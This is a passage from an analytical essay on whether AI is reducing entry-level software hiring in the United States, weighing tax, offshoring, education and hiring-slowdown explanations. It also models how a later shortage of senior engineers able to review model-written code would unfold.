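From 2022, American companies had to spread the cost of research and development, including software developers' pay, over several years when calculating their taxable profit. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers had no profit to tax under the old rule, but under the new one it owed tax on most of the million in the first year. This made developers more expensive during the period this research covers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, but the gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI has continued to widen.

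Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the tax explanation by leaving out technology firms and, separately, computer occupations. The gap shrank slightly without technology firms and stayed about the same without computer occupations. The tax rule can't explain what happened to young accountants, but it may still explain part of the decline among young software developers, the group most relevant here. Crane and Soto also found the slowdown in industries with few programmers, where they think the rule may have mattered less. Neither test shows how much the rule reduced the hiring of beginners.

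Offshoring is harder to rule out. The gap among young workers also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. Companies can't easily move those jobs abroad, but they can move programming. If a company replaced American programmers with programmers in another country, programmers would make up a smaller share of its American workforce. Crane and Soto would expect to see the same change if AI had replaced the programmers. None of these three studies directly measures offshoring of junior programming work.

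Adjusting for education changes the payroll results the most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap fell from 18 points to 9 in their main sample for this test, and from 19 points to 6 in another sample, where it was no longer statistically significant. Students who graduated after the pandemic may have learned less, which would make companies reluctant to hire them. AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. AI could therefore account for half the headline gap or less.

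A general slowdown in hiring could also look like a bias against beginners. Suppose an occupation takes on 100 people aged 22 every year, so that it employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. If companies halve their hiring at every age for two years, this group shrinks to 300. The number of 45-year-olds hardly changes, because most of them already have their jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes an objection of this kind to some estimates of entry-level job losses. The objection is weaker against the payroll study, which compares young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs. Graduates start work later, so they depend more on recent hiring, but the gap between exposed and other jobs also appears in jobs that don't require a degree.

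### Studies that find little or no effect

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarizes several studies that found no effect of AI on employment or attributed the decline to something else. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States. This finding is compatible with a serious loss of entry-level jobs. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's payroll sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in the jobs young people held in those two groups removes about 0.5% of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11), which could easily go undetected in a study of total employment.

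Two other findings cast doubt on whether AI is responsible. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot may change a company less than hiring a specialist to automate its work, which could explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger got a different result. In the United States, Lambert and Schindler found that the decline in junior hiring disappeared when they accounted for remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline.

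Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in ADP's payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap could be chance. ADP's customers are larger than the average firm, and some beginners may have gone to small companies outside its sample. But in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The payroll figures may therefore overstate the problem for the whole economy, but not by much for software.

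Together, the studies make it likely that American companies are employing fewer beginners in software than they otherwise would, and that AI is part of the reason. AI's share of the decline has probably been larger since 2024 than before, but its size is still uncertain.

### Why a shortage would appear late

Even a large cut in hiring would take years to reduce the number of experienced engineers. Suppose a country has 1,000 senior engineers who can judge a model's repairs. Each year 5% of them leave and 100 beginners enter the profession, half of whom become senior after eight years. The country loses 50 seniors a year and gains 50, so their number stays the same, and a cut in hiring would not start to reduce it until eight years later.

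Now suppose that only 80 beginners enter each year. For eight years nothing happens to the number of seniors, because the people being promoted started before the cut. After that, only 40 become senior each year. The number of seniors after *n* years of these smaller promotions is

seniors = 800 + 200 × 0.95ⁿ

It approaches 800 because 5% of 800 is 40, at which point departures and promotions balance again.

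| Years since the cut | 80 entrants a year from then on | 80 entrants a year, then 100 again after year 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 955 | 955 |
| 18 | 920 | 920 |
| 21 | 903 | 903 |
| 28 | 872 | 932 |
| Eventually | 800 | 1,000 |

In the last column, companies notice the shortage after losing 45 seniors and immediately return to hiring 100 beginners a year. They still lose another 52 seniors before the first new recruits become senior. A company that foresaw the shortage would have little reason to act alone, since competitors could hire the people it trained.

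A short slump in hiring reduces the number of seniors much less. If companies hired 80 beginners a year for three years because of high interest rates and then returned to 100, the number of seniors would fall only to about 971. The cause of the decline therefore matters. Interest rates and overhiring are temporary, but a model that does beginners' work is likely to keep improving.

A cut of 20% may also be too large. It is close to the 19% in the payroll study, but actual employment of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11%. If the number of entrants fell to 89, the number of seniors would approach 890. Hiring could also recover if companies come to believe, as Beck does, that juniors with AI tools pay for themselves sooner.

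Changes in university enrolment would take even longer to affect the number of senior engineers. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) describes a difficult job market for new graduates, especially in software development. A student who chose another subject in 2026 because of this would otherwise have entered the job market in about 2030 and become a senior engineer in about 2038.

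### If the need for judges changes

The example so far assumes that the country always needs 1,000 judges. If the need grew by 2% a year, it would reach about 1,430 after 18 years. The country would then be short of about 430 judges with 100 beginners a year and 510 with 80, so growth in demand would cause far more of the shortage than the cut in hiring. If the need instead fell by 2% a year, the country would need only about 695 judges by then, and even with 80 beginners a year it would have about 225 too many.

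Demand for developers could rise or fall. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that automation makes software cheaper and better and leads to new products, so people may buy enough additional software to raise the number of developers. But more developers would not necessarily mean more people who can judge code, since companies might use models to check the additional code. If models overtake the best engineers within a few years, a shortage of senior engineers may never matter.

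### If beginners learn less

A change in the share of beginners who learn to judge a model's work has the same effect as a change in the number of beginners. If 100 enter each year but only 40% learn to do this, the country again gains 40 qualified people a year and the total approaches 800. If companies hire 80 and only 40% succeed, it gains 32 a year, and the total falls to about 856 after 18 years and approaches 640. Better training could prevent the shortage, because 80 beginners a year would be enough if 62.5% of them succeeded.

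If models helped beginners become senior in six years instead of eight, the number of judges would rise once but would still approach 800, as long as only 40 people succeeded each year. Keeping existing judges would help more. If 4% left each year instead of 5%, 40 promotions a year would sustain 1,000 judges. But if engineers who only supervise agents lose their skill, as Bainbridge's argument implies, the country would lose judges faster. At 6% a year, the number would approach 667.

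Payroll records would not show either kind of loss, because companies could keep promoting people on schedule and the number of engineers with a senior title could stay at 1,000. Companies could detect the problem much sooner by planting known faults in pull requests. A company that tested its beginners this way after two years and compared them with earlier recruits would have about six years to change the beginners' training before it had to rely on them as seniors.
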